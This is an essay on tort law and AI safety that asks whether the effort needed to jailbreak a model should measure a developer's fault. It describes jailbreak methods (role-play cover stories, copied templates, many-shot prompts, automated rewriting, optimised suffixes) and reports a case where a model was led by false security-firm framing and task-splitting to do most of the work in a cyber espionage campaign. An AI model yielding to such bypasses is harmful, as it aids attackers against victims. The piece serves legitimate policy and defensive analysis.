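# Attacker effort as a measure of developer fault when AI safeguards are bypassed

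## What does it mean to judge developers by how hard their safeguards are to bypass?

AI developers add safeguards to their models to prevent harmful use, and users find ways around them. A model should refuse, for example, to explain how to make a toxic gas or to write software that locks a hospital's files for ransom. Getting past that refusal sometimes takes one extra sentence in the request and sometimes takes experts weeks. If people are harmed, a court or regulator may have to decide whether the developer shares the blame, and one possible measure of that blame is how hard the attacker had to work.

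Two invented cases illustrate the idea. In one, a man with no technical background asks a chatbot how to make a toxic gas, and the chatbot refuses. He asks again, adding a sentence that casts the chatbot as a character in a story, and gets full instructions. In the other, security specialists spend five weeks trying to get the same instructions from a rival company's chatbot. They open new accounts as the company closes the old ones, and they write software that tries thousands of variations of the request until one works. In each case, somebody then makes the gas, and it puts ten people in hospital.

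The harm is the same in both cases, but the two developers don't seem equally to blame. The company whose chatbot's safeguards failed against a line of role-play seems not to have tried very hard, or at least not to have checked them. That impression could be wrong. The company may have tested for months and missed one unusual gap, and its rival's safeguards may have held for five weeks because the specialists were unlucky. The impression is still strong enough to examine carefully, which requires some terms from both engineering and law.

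### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to stop a model producing harmful output. Large developers use several in layers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the company's Claude Fable 5 model, describes training the model to decline dangerous requests and later analysing usage for patterns of misuse. Classifiers operate between these two layers. They are smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. OpenAI describes much the same layers for its GPT-6 Astra model. Engineers call this defence in depth, and they hope that an attacker who gets past one layer will run into the next.

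Users can talk a language model out of a refusal because the refusal is a learned tendency, not a fixed rule like the one that keeps a file closed without the password. Developers train the model on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, and it learns to refuse requests that resemble those examples. The model usually still has the knowledge needed to answer. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes what happened when the institute's staff posed as attackers. Their successful attacks drew out forbidden information about as accurate as a similarly capable model would supply with no safeguards. An attacker therefore only has to put the request in a form that does not trigger the refusal.

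*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, notes that attackers can disguise a request by putting it in an unusual form that the model has had less safety training against. Classifiers have a related weakness because they are often smaller than the model they guard. The UK AI Security Institute points out that an attacker and a capable model might converse in a language or code that the classifier cannot follow.

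A deeper difficulty, which better training alone will not remove, is that many requests are harmful or harmless depending on who makes them. Security professionals break into computer systems, with the owners' permission, to find the holes before criminals do. Anthropic says in its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards that what separates this work from a crime is who is doing it and under what authorisation. A user can lie about both. A developer can block anything doubtful, but then honest users lose out. Anthropic chose to block a wide band of probably innocent requests on Fable 5, and by its own account many users complained. Any notion of "reasonable" protection has to take the harm to honest users into account.

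A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce what its safeguards exist to block. People disagree about what qualifies, partly because jailbreaks differ enormously in what they unlock. Some only get the model to answer probably innocent requests that the developer had blocked to be safe, while others yield only one harmful output. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one.

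Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Serious harm often takes many steps, and someone with a universal jailbreak can get help with all of them without finding a new jailbreak each time. Definitions vary, though. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of the domains they test. The UK testers look for answers close in accuracy to those of an unprotected model. A technique could pass one of these tests and fail the other, which would matter if a lawsuit depended on whether a universal jailbreak existed.

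### Fault, and liability without it

Fault here means fault in the legal sense, a failure to take the care that a reasonable developer would have taken. Such failures are covered by negligence, a branch of tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. A person suing for negligence must prove four things: duty, breach, causation and damage.

If the ten people in hospital sued the company whose chatbot's safeguards were bypassed through role-play, they would first have to show that it owed them a duty of care. This is often easy in American law because, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm. They would also have to show breach, meaning that the company failed to take that care. Courts weigh the foreseeable risks, the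 gravity of the possible harm and the burden of better precautions, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). The third requirement is causation, which fails if the poisoner would have succeeded just as well using a library book. Finally, they must have suffered actual damage, and their injuries meet that requirement.

The poisoner's own choice to make the gas complicates the case against the developer. Courts have often held that a criminal's free choice relieves a careless company of liability for the victim's injury, but van der Merwe and colleagues write that the modern tendency is to accept this defense only if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies would have trouble arguing that, since many of them publicly warn of misuse. Evidence that misuse is foreseeable has also grown since 2024. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken.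 Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible, though not certain, that existing law would hold a developer liable if it released a powerful model without reasonably effective safeguards and a criminal then used the model to do damage he could not otherwise have done. Courts can read "foreseeable" broadly or narrowly, and some American courts have protected gun manufacturers from suits over predictable misuse.

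Under strict liability, by contrast, a company pays for certain harms however careful it was. Blasting with dynamite is the textbook example. If the explosion damages a neighbour's house, the neighbour does not have to prove that the crew made a mistake in laying the charge. If strict liability covered AI models, both of the invented companies would be liable for the gas, and the specialists' five weeks would be irrelevant as evidence of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider it conceivable that courts could place the most powerful AI systems in this category, but observe that courts seldom add to it. The rules for defective products, which might also apply, combine elements of strict liability with ones closer to negligence.

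Attacker effort therefore matters most where liability depends on fault, mainly in deciding whether the developer breached its duty of care. It may also matter somewhat to foreseeability, since a developer can more easily anticipate a one-line trick than an attack that took five weeks of specialist work.

### Two claims about attacker effort

Attacker effort is the time, money, computation and attempts an attacker uses to bypass a safeguard. Sophistication is the skill, knowledge and access the bypass requires. A bypass can require much of one and little of the other. A specialist with rare knowledge may need ten minutes, while a beginner may leave a downloaded program running for a month. Ranking developers by the effort needed to bypass their safeguards could therefore produce quite a different order from ranking them by the sophistication needed.

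The intuition about the two chatbots contains two separate claims. The sliding-scale claim is that a developer's fault rises as the effort needed to bypass its safeguards falls. The threshold claim is that some particular cost of elicitation can mark reasonable robustness, the level of resistance to bypass below which a developer counts as at fault. The cost of elicitation is the total an attacker can expect to spend, including on failed attempts, to obtain the harmful output.

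Suppose it costs an attacker \$50, \$5,000 and \$500,000 to get the same dangerous instructions from three different models. On the sliding-scale claim, the developer of the \$50 model is most at fault, the developer of the \$5,000 model less so, and the developer of the \$500,000 model least. On the threshold claim, if the line is set at \$1,000, only the \$50 model fails. The other two developers pass, and the hundredfold difference between them has no legal effect. Someone could accept the sliding scale but doubt that anyone can say where the line belongs, or accept a line as a rough minimum but doubt that effort measures degrees of blame on either side of it.

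Timm and colleagues offer something like a working model of the threshold claim. Their "Minimal Standard" would require the most advanced models to withstand known or easily discovered jailbreaks built from a set of widely available techniques. Their argument is about care as much as security, because a developer could meet the standard by adopting defences that competitors have described publicly and already use. They also estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model, and the estimates differ more than a hundredfold. But they do not use any dollar figure as the threshold for passing, and they say that a model which meets the standard may still be insecure. Failing is meant to give a court or a customer strong evidence about a model, while passing gives them much weaker evidence.

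### Why a bypass alone proves so little

Somebody nearly always gets past a developer's safeguards, so holding the developer at fault for any bypass would be simpler than measuring attacker effort but would put nearly every developer at fault. The UK AI Security Institute reported at the end of 2025 that its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they had tested. They found another in 2026, against the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

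Extensive testing doesn't guarantee that safeguards will hold either. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of the GPT-5.6 models. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then withstood every jailbreak that Timm and colleagues tried on it in July 2026. But by 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave had reported that researchers had found a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. A model's clean record may therefore only mean that nobody able to bypass its safeguards has tried yet.

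If every bypass proved fault, every developer would be at fault almost all the time, and negligence would in effect become strict liability. If bypasses never counted because all systems have them, even a company whose safeguards fail against role-play prompts would avoid blame. A fault standard has to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, and attacker effort is an obvious candidate for doing so.

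There is some evidence that attacker effort is a good measure of developer fault. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on certain recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. It attributed the difference mostly to how much work and money companies had put into building, testing and deploying defences. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. If they were, an easy bypass would be weak evidence of a lack of diligence. However, the finding is a generalisation across companies, and a court would have to judge one company and one failure. The Institute also found that a single model could be well defended on some subjects and badly defended on others, so an easy bypass in one area may reflect a decision about priorities, which may or may not have been reasonable.

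Governments have already had to act without an agreed measure of how hard safeguards are to bypass. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports a US official's confirmation that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the company, the order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify some software flaws.

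Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues against treating any bypass as damning. According to the statement, testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and probably no developer could achieve perfect resistance. It also argues that a rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. Anthropic later added that weaker models, both its own and other companies', could find the same flaws. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests.

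The order was a national security measure, no court ruled on fault, and most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose. Anthropic said it had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or "very expensive to produce", which amounts to asking to be judged by attacker effort. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfection, but it does not establish that Fable 5 was robust enough because, as Anthropic acknowledged, governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should make them act.

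## How much effort do different attacks take?

The effort needed to find a bypass for the first time (discovery effort) is usually much higher than the effort needed to apply one that somebody else has already found (reuse effort). For example, a specialist may spend a month developing a jailbreak that another person can copy in a minute.

Published figures sometimes mix the effort of discovering an attack with the effort of reusing one. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart and reported that the newer one's safeguards against biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort to break. On the older system, a tester needed ten minutes, mainly to reuse an attack, since the weakness was already publicly known. On the newer one, a tester needed more than seven hours to develop a new universal jailbreak. The comparison is still informative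 because a tester who could have used a known weakness on the newer system would presumably have done so. But an attacker who already has the new jailbreak might need much less time.

The table below lists eight kinds of attack, roughly in order of how much effort they take to discover. Only some have published measurements, so several entries are estimates.

| Attack | Effort to find | Effort to reuse | Skill and access | Against 2026 models |
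|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | None | None | An ordinary account | Works on some subjects and models |
| Long conversation | Possibly many hours, but none of it aimed at evasion | Hard to repeat exactly | An ordinary account | Little public testing |
| One-line role-play | Minutes | Seconds | Everyday language | Works on weaker safeguards; often one part of a larger attack |
| Copied template | Someone else has done the work | 10 to 15 minutes | Ability to search online | Works unchanged on some models, fails on others |
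| Many-shot prompt | Moderate | Minutes, plus the price of a very long prompt | A model that accepts long inputs | Little public testing |
| Automated rewriting | Some programming, then computer time | Minutes | A second model | Old published prompts mostly fail; new searches may not |
| Optimised suffix | Heavy computation | Seconds | Machine-learning skill and an open model | Old published strings mostly fail; new searches may not |
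| Expert-built attack | Hours to weeks | Minutes, until the developer fixes it | Rare expertise | Works on most systems, given enough time |

### Requests that need no trick

The attack that takes the least effort is asking directly for harmful help. In 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots by posing as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Eight of the ten would help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97 per cent. The help included school maps and places to buy weapons near a particular location, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union online safety programme.

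Much of that information is public, and a chatbot can't reasonably refuse to tell people where a school is. But the researchers included hints of extremist views in their prompts, which gave some reason for suspicion.

Requests for technical instructions are much less likely to succeed. Timm and colleagues sent four leading models 360 plain requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They repeated each request ten times, to imitate somebody who keeps asking, and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies gave substantial help. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. All 17 successes came from the half of the set made up of narrow technical questions, and none from the 180 requests that made a harmful purpose obvious.

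The same pattern appears in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. The model refused most of 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw. A user who leaves out the motive may therefore need no jailbreak. It is debatable whether that is a failure of the safeguards, since honest security researchers do the same work.

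Safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation without anyone planning it. Each message looks harmless on its own, but the conversation drifts towards something the model would have refused at the start. Timm and colleagues recommend that filters take the conversation's history into account because harmful intent may be spread over several messages. Their own tests would mostly miss this problem because they consist of one message and at most a scripted follow-up. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger emerges from the broader context rather than from an explicit request.

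Long conversations complicate any measure based on attacker effort. A lonely or distressed user might exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot before it says something dangerous. That takes more time than most jailbreaks, but the user wasn't trying to bypass anything, so the developer could hardly cite those hours as proof that its safeguards were strong. The measure should count only effort directed at the bypass.

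### Role-play and copied templates

One-line role-play is the simplest deliberate jailbreak. The user adds a sentence giving the model a character to play or falsely claiming a job that would justify the request. Anyone can think of one in a few minutes. Timm and colleagues include role-play among the 67 techniques in their toolkit, but they test techniques in combination, so their results don't show how often a single line is enough. It probably is sometimes, since the UK testers found that basic jailbreaks still work on certain recent systems.

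A template is ready-made text with a gap for the harmful request. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried one on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model that had refused all their harmful requests when they asked plainly. Someone had posted the template on social media for use on an earlier DeepSeek model. It worked unchanged on every request, and the attack took the testers about 15 minutes.

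The testers also built two attacks. One used a made-up special authorisation for the user and took 45 minutes to develop. It required access to the system message, which holds the standing instructions that an app builder gives a model. The other took 150 minutes and also required the ability to write the beginning of the model's reply. Software developers who pay for direct access to a model may be able to do both, but people who use an ordinary chatbot app generally can't. Each attack worked on 99.6 per cent of requests, slightly less often than the template that the testers had copied. Ten times the effort and more demanding access did not produce a more successful attack, so the effort somebody put into an attack can be a poor guide to how much was needed to bypass the model's safeguards.

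Copied templates do much worse against some other models. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2 and picked the most effective, but even that one tended to make the model's answers to malicious cyber questions less detailed. In an earlier evaluation, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, found that a common jailbreaking technique got the most secure DeepSeek model of the time to answer 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies to be less effective because developers patch widely shared prompts, so they adapt the idea behind a public jailbreak instead of copying its wording.

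Of the low-effort attacks, a copied template most directly raises a question of fault when it succeeds, because the developer could have found the text as easily as the attacker did and tested it before release. A company that runs its own model can still patch it after release, but Struppek and colleagues point out that nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

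### Attacks that use long prompts or computation

Many-shot attacks fill a long prompt with faked examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and put the real request at the end. Anil and colleagues described them in 2024, when models could already accept inputs long enough to hold many examples. The attacker needs little technical skill and can reuse the same examples for many different requests, but has to pay for the extra text each time. Timm and colleagues include a shorter version, with a few faked turns of conversation. Since they combine it with other techniques, there is little public evidence on how well the long version works alone against 2026 models.

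In automated rewriting, a second model reads each of the target's refusals, rewrites the request and tries again until a version works. The attacker has to do some programming to set this up, but each further attempt then takes little of the attacker's time.

Optimised suffixes are strings of text, often meaningless to a reader, that a program attaches to the end of a harmful request. Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known method in 2023. The program repeatedly changes small pieces of the string and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request. It needs the model's parameters, so an attacker can't run it directly on a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra. The attacker has to find a string on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one.

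Most of the old jailbreaks published from these searches no longer work. The cloud company Ubicloud ran stored jailbreaks from one rewriting method and one suffix method against four current models, and three of the four resisted all of them. But an attacker can run a new search against a new model, so this result is only limited evidence that the models resist the methods themselves. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues did not test techniques of this kind because each one requires a long search against the live model, which makes them powerful but much more expensive.

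### Computation as a common scale

A tester's 45 minutes are hard to compare with a program's thousands of trial strings. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compare different attacks by counting the arithmetic operations that computers perform during each. They object to the usual attack success rate because it ignores how much effort an attack takes. If one model writes a defamatory article at the first request and another only at the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts scores both as complete failures.

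Their study covers ten small open models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, and three attacks: templates, automated rewriting and optimised suffixes. Each attack gets up to ten rounds per harmful request, and another model judges whether it has succeeded. They estimate a model's computation as twice the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs, to process 250 tokens. They then add up the computation for all the models involved.

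Their main measure is compute to 50% risk, the average computation spent per request by the time an attack has succeeded on half of the requests:

$$C_{50} = \min_{\lambda}\left\{\bar{C}(\lambda) : \hat{R}(\lambda) \geq 0.5\right\}$$

Here λ is the number of rounds the attacker may use, R̂(λ) is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within that many rounds, and C̄(λ) is the average computation used per request. If the attack never succeeds on half of the requests, the required computation counts as infinite. The average includes requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded, so the computation per successful answer is up to twice as high.

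The table lists compute to 50% risk, in TFLOPs, for eight of the models on a standard set of 200 harmful requests. The four Tulu3 models are the same 8-billion-parameter model at successive stages of training.

| Model | Optimised suffix | Automated rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 base | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Tulu3-SFT | Never reached | Never reached | 52 |
| Tulu3-DPO | 521 | 80 | 41 |
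| Tulu3-RLVR | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3-4B | Never reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 | 45 | 25 |

On Tulu3-DPO, automated rewriting takes about twice as much computation as templates, and suffix optimisation takes about 13 times as much. More computation does not reliably make an attack more successful. After ten rounds on this model, rewriting had succeeded on 75 per cent of requests, templates on 67 per cent and suffixes on 52 per cent. Because templates take the least computation, a sensible attacker would try them first.

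Later training can also undo some of a developer's earlier safety work. Tulu3 was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned from examples of good answers. Two further stages, one based on preferences between answers and the other on rewards for verifiably correct ones, halved the effort a template attack required. Larger models were not much safer against low-effort attacks. The largest Qwen2.5 model in the study took 20 times as much effort to break with suffix attacks as the smallest, but less than three times as much with templates.

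Qwen3-4B-SafeRL had extra safety training, so breaking it took more compute with rewriting attacks and slightly more with template attacks. But suffix attacks succeeded on half of the requests at 189 TFLOPs, while on the ordinary Qwen3-4B they never reached that rate. If a court looked only at suffix attacks, the developer who had done more safety work would look more careless.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested whether attackers can save money by searching for a suffix on one model and using it on another. Suffixes from Qwen2.5 0.5B worked on 15 per cent of requests to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. (The paper gives Tulu3-DPO as the source of the suffixes when describing its methods, but the Qwen model when reporting its results.) The success rate rose quickly over the first few rounds, then levelled off well below half. Reusing suffixes this way is therefore cheap but unreliable,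 which might suit an attacker with many possible targets better than one who needs a particular answer.

The effort also depends on the kind of harm the attacker wants to cause. On Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, template attacks took up to about five times as much computation for some categories of harm as for others. Harassment took the most and cybercrime the least. A single figure for the whole model would hide this difference, and the model's resistance to harassment requests would matter little to a victim of cybercrime.

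These results cover models far smaller than the leading ones, and Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed around particular defences. The scale also leaves out human skill and access, which matter more than computation for some attacks. The main obstacle to a suffix attack on these models is knowing how to run one, because even the suffix runs took only three to ten hours on a single graphics card for all 200 requests, or roughly one to three minutes per request.

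### Expert-built attacks

In 2026, generally only professional jailbreakers can get past the strongest safeguards, and the published times for doing so are more often hours than weeks. UK testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them as a test. Longer efforts can fail, as Anthropic says thousands of hours of testing on Fable 5 did.

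The expert time an attack takes, like the computation, varies with the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk FAR.AI published, the speaker says one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

Timm and colleagues' results give some idea of how much skill helps. When software combined techniques at random, 63 of 1,000 combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one subject, and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced tester then put together 500 combinations by judgement, and 385 of them worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. The tester's success rate was about 12 times the random rate on Grok and about 26 times on Gemini. The tester mostly exploited weak subjects that the random search had already exposed, so a patient amateur with the toolkit could have found them too, but more slowly. Neither approach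 produced a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Professional testers may also have advantages that criminals lack. OpenAI describes the UK Institute's testing of its biological safeguards as an ongoing collaboration, so those testers don't have to worry about losing their accounts. The Institute also expects that a novice would take far longer than its staff did to develop a comparable attack. The time an expert takes is therefore a low estimate of the time most attackers would need to discover the same jailbreak, though not of the time they would need to reuse it.

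### Sophisticated attackers can use simple attacks

An attacker's skill is easily confused with the difficulty of the bypass. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude, through the company's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of these organisations. Anthropic calls the operation highly sophisticated and estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

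The group got past Claude's training mainly by role-play. Its operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked innocent, so Claude did not recognise the overall purpose. Most of their hacking tools were freely available, and they wrote their own code mainly to make the pieces work together. The volume of activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them.

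This account comes from the company whose safeguards failed, though it hardly flatters the company. Building a system that could run many intrusions at once took money and expertise, but persuading the model to take part required only a cover story that an amateur could have invented, along with dividing the work into tasks, which helped to hide its purpose. Still, a developer shouldn't get credit for strong safeguards just because the people who got past them were spies. The relevant effort is what the bypass required, which may be far less than the attacker was capable of.

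### Four test cases

Any rule that ties fault to attacker effort should produce a defensible result in at least four hypothetical cases. In each, a chatbot gives instructions for making a toxic gas, and people are hurt.

The first is an ordinary conversation. A user with no technical skill talks to the chatbot for weeks without planning or trying to bypass its safeguards, and its refusals gradually weaken until it provides the instructions.

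The second is one-line role-play, as in the earlier example of the man with no technical background. Finding a prompt that works takes a few minutes and requires only an ordinary account.

In the third case, the user finds a template online, pastes in the request and gets the instructions within 15 minutes. Somebody else did the work of working out the template, perhaps months earlier, and the developer could have found it online too.

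The fourth case is an attack built by experts, such as the specialists' five-week effort in the earlier example. If the specialists post their jailbreak online, a stranger can use it to get the same instructions in 15 minutes, and that stranger's attack belongs to the third case.

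## Why would an easy bypass show that the developer was at fault?

An easy bypass seems to count against a developer because the developer should have foreseen it, ordinary testing would have found it, and many people can use it, which makes harm more likely. Each of these inferences can be wrong, and they leave out how burdensome it would have been to prevent the bypass, which can matter as much as how easy the bypass was.

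### Three inferences from ease

The man who got instructions for a toxic gas by adding a line of role-play used an idea that might occur to almost anyone, so it should have occurred to the developer. The law also expects more foresight from a manufacturer than from an ordinary person. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law article about tracing blame for what AI systems do, cites the American rule that courts treat a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, says that developers can't plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but that the law would not expect them to apply cutting-edge research that few people use in practice. On this view, every developer should anticipate role-play, but a developer might be excused for some time for not anticipating a newly invented way of computing suffixes.

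Whether an attack was foreseeable depends largely on how it is described. Choi explains that the precise manner of an injury is unimportant so long as the developer should have foreseen its general nature. The specialists' five-week attack was as foreseeable as the role-play if both are described as "somebody will talk the model into helping a poisoner", but neither was foreseeable down to the exact wording of the prompt. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, accepts that foreseeability in general helps to establish that a developer owed some duty of care, but denies that it settles how to divide fault between developer and user. The ease of a bypass is therefore most informative at an intermediate level of description, about whether the developer should have expected this type of technique.

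The inference from testing is easier to make precise. Suppose that a share *p* of the attempts a tester might make would succeed, and that the tester makes *n* attempts at random. The chance that all of them fail, so that the tester misses the weakness, is

$$(1-p)^n$$

In Timm and colleagues' tests of random combinations of techniques, *p* was about 0.018 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer that tried 200 such combinations would have had about a 3 per cent chance of finding none that worked. A developer that released a model with this weakness would therefore probably have tested very little, or found the problem and decided to accept it.

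But a bypass can be easy to use and still be hard to find. If one attempt in 100,000 works, 200 attempts will miss it 99.8 per cent of the time, even if the successful prompt is one short sentence. Whether testing would have caught a bypass therefore depends on the effort needed to find it, which a victim cannot establish just by showing that the prompt was short. The exception is a template already circulating on social media, because testers could have found it there.

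*Operational Agency* treats a failure to do rigorous adversarial testing as strong evidence that a developer breached its duty of care. It also describes "brittle" safeguards, which users can easily get around, as an unreasonable design choice if more robust alternatives were feasible. That condition is important because a brittle safeguard may be the best anyone could have built at a tolerable price.

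The third inference depends on reuse effort. If a bypass takes a minute and an ordinary account, nearly everyone who wants to misuse the model can use it. If it takes rare expertise, few can, at least until an expert publishes it. The three inferences can also conflict. For example, many users could wear down a chatbot's refusals in a long, innocent conversation, but single-message tests would miss the problem. Fault then depends mainly on whether the developer should have tested long conversations, and the small amount of skill involved doesn't answer that question.

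In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Calo, Evtimov and colleagues argued for a link between ease and fault before chatbots were in wide use. Some of them had shown that a person could fool image-recognition software, of the kind a driverless car might use, into reading a stop sign as a speed limit. They argue that failing to anticipate such tricks is as irresponsible as poor computer security in general, and they suggest that regulators scrutinise companies whose systems are "too easy (whatever that comes to mean) to trick". They admit in the parenthesis that they had no measure of ease. They come closer to one by suggesting that the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, could treat weak resistance to known techniques as a separate kind of unfair practice. But some known techniques, such as optimised suffixes, are not easy.

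### The Hand formula

American lawyers often express the trade-off between risk and precaution with a formula from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, men from a tug badly readjusted the mooring lines of the barge *Anna C* in New York Harbor. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. The barge sank, and the court had to decide whether its owner shared the blame.

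Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take a precaution is at fault if

$$B < P \times L$$

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because tugs were constantly shifting barges in wartime and somebody was likely to do the work carelessly. But Hand also wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", counting the attendant's loss of freedom as part of the burden of keeping someone aboard.

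*Operational Agency* applies the formula to AI, with B as the cost and effort of building robust safeguards. Attacker effort belongs in P, because more people will use a bypass that takes less effort. B is the developer's burden of preventing the bypass, and it should include what honest users lose. Attacker effort and the developer's burden can vary independently, since a one-minute trick may cost millions to prevent and an attack that took months to devise may cost very little to prevent.

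An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to misuse a model. An easy bypass is within reach of 60 per cent of them, and a hard one is within reach of 1 per cent. One per cent of the uses lead to harm, which costs the victims \$500,000 each time. The expected yearly losses are

$$\text{easy bypass: } 1{,}000 \times 0.60 \times 0.01 \times \$500{,}000 = \$3{,}000{,}000$$

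$$\text{hard bypass: } 1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \times \$500{,}000 = \$50{,}000$$

The table compares these losses with the yearly cost of four possible fixes, each of which is assumed to stop the bypass completely.

| Bypass | Expected loss (P × L) | Cost of the fix (B) | Does the developer owe the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | \$3 million | \$200,000 | Yes |
| Easy | \$3 million | \$5 million in blocked legitimate use | No |
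| Hard | \$50,000 | \$20,000 filter | Yes |
| Hard | \$50,000 | \$200,000 filter | No |

A developer that leaves the easy bypass open is at fault if the \$200,000 fix exists, but not if the only fix costs \$5 million. A developer that leaves the hard bypass open is at fault if a \$20,000 filter would have stopped it. The ease of a bypass therefore doesn't determine fault by itself, but it matters a great deal, because the easy bypass makes the expected loss 60 times as large and so justifies far more expensive precautions.

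Changing the other figures can reverse these results even if attacker effort stays the same. If only ten would-be misusers a year came across the model, the easy bypass would cause an expected loss of \$30,000, and the developer would not be obliged to make the \$200,000 fix. A large company could therefore be at fault for a weakness when a small company with the same weakness was not. The people capable of a hard bypass may also be capable of greater damage. If each harmful use of the hard bypass cost \$50 million, the expected loss would be \$5 million, more than from the easy bypass.

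Attackers can also switch between bypasses. Suppose the model has a second easy bypass, and 590 of the 600 people who could use the first could use the second instead. Fixing only the first would stop ten people and save \$50,000 a year, so the \$200,000 fix would no longer seem worth it. By this reasoning, a developer could ignore every weakness in a model because there were so many. A court should compare the cost of fixing the whole group with the loss the group causes, and a victim's lawyer would be wise to present the case that way.

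However, courts rarely decide cases by this arithmetic. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, found that Hand mentioned a test of this kind in only 11 opinions and did not use it to decide negligence in any of them. Federal appeals courts cited *Carroll Towing* 57 times up to July 2002, and 25 of those citations came from the court where Richard Posner, the formula's best-known academic defender, was a judge. Standard jury instructions almost never include the formula.

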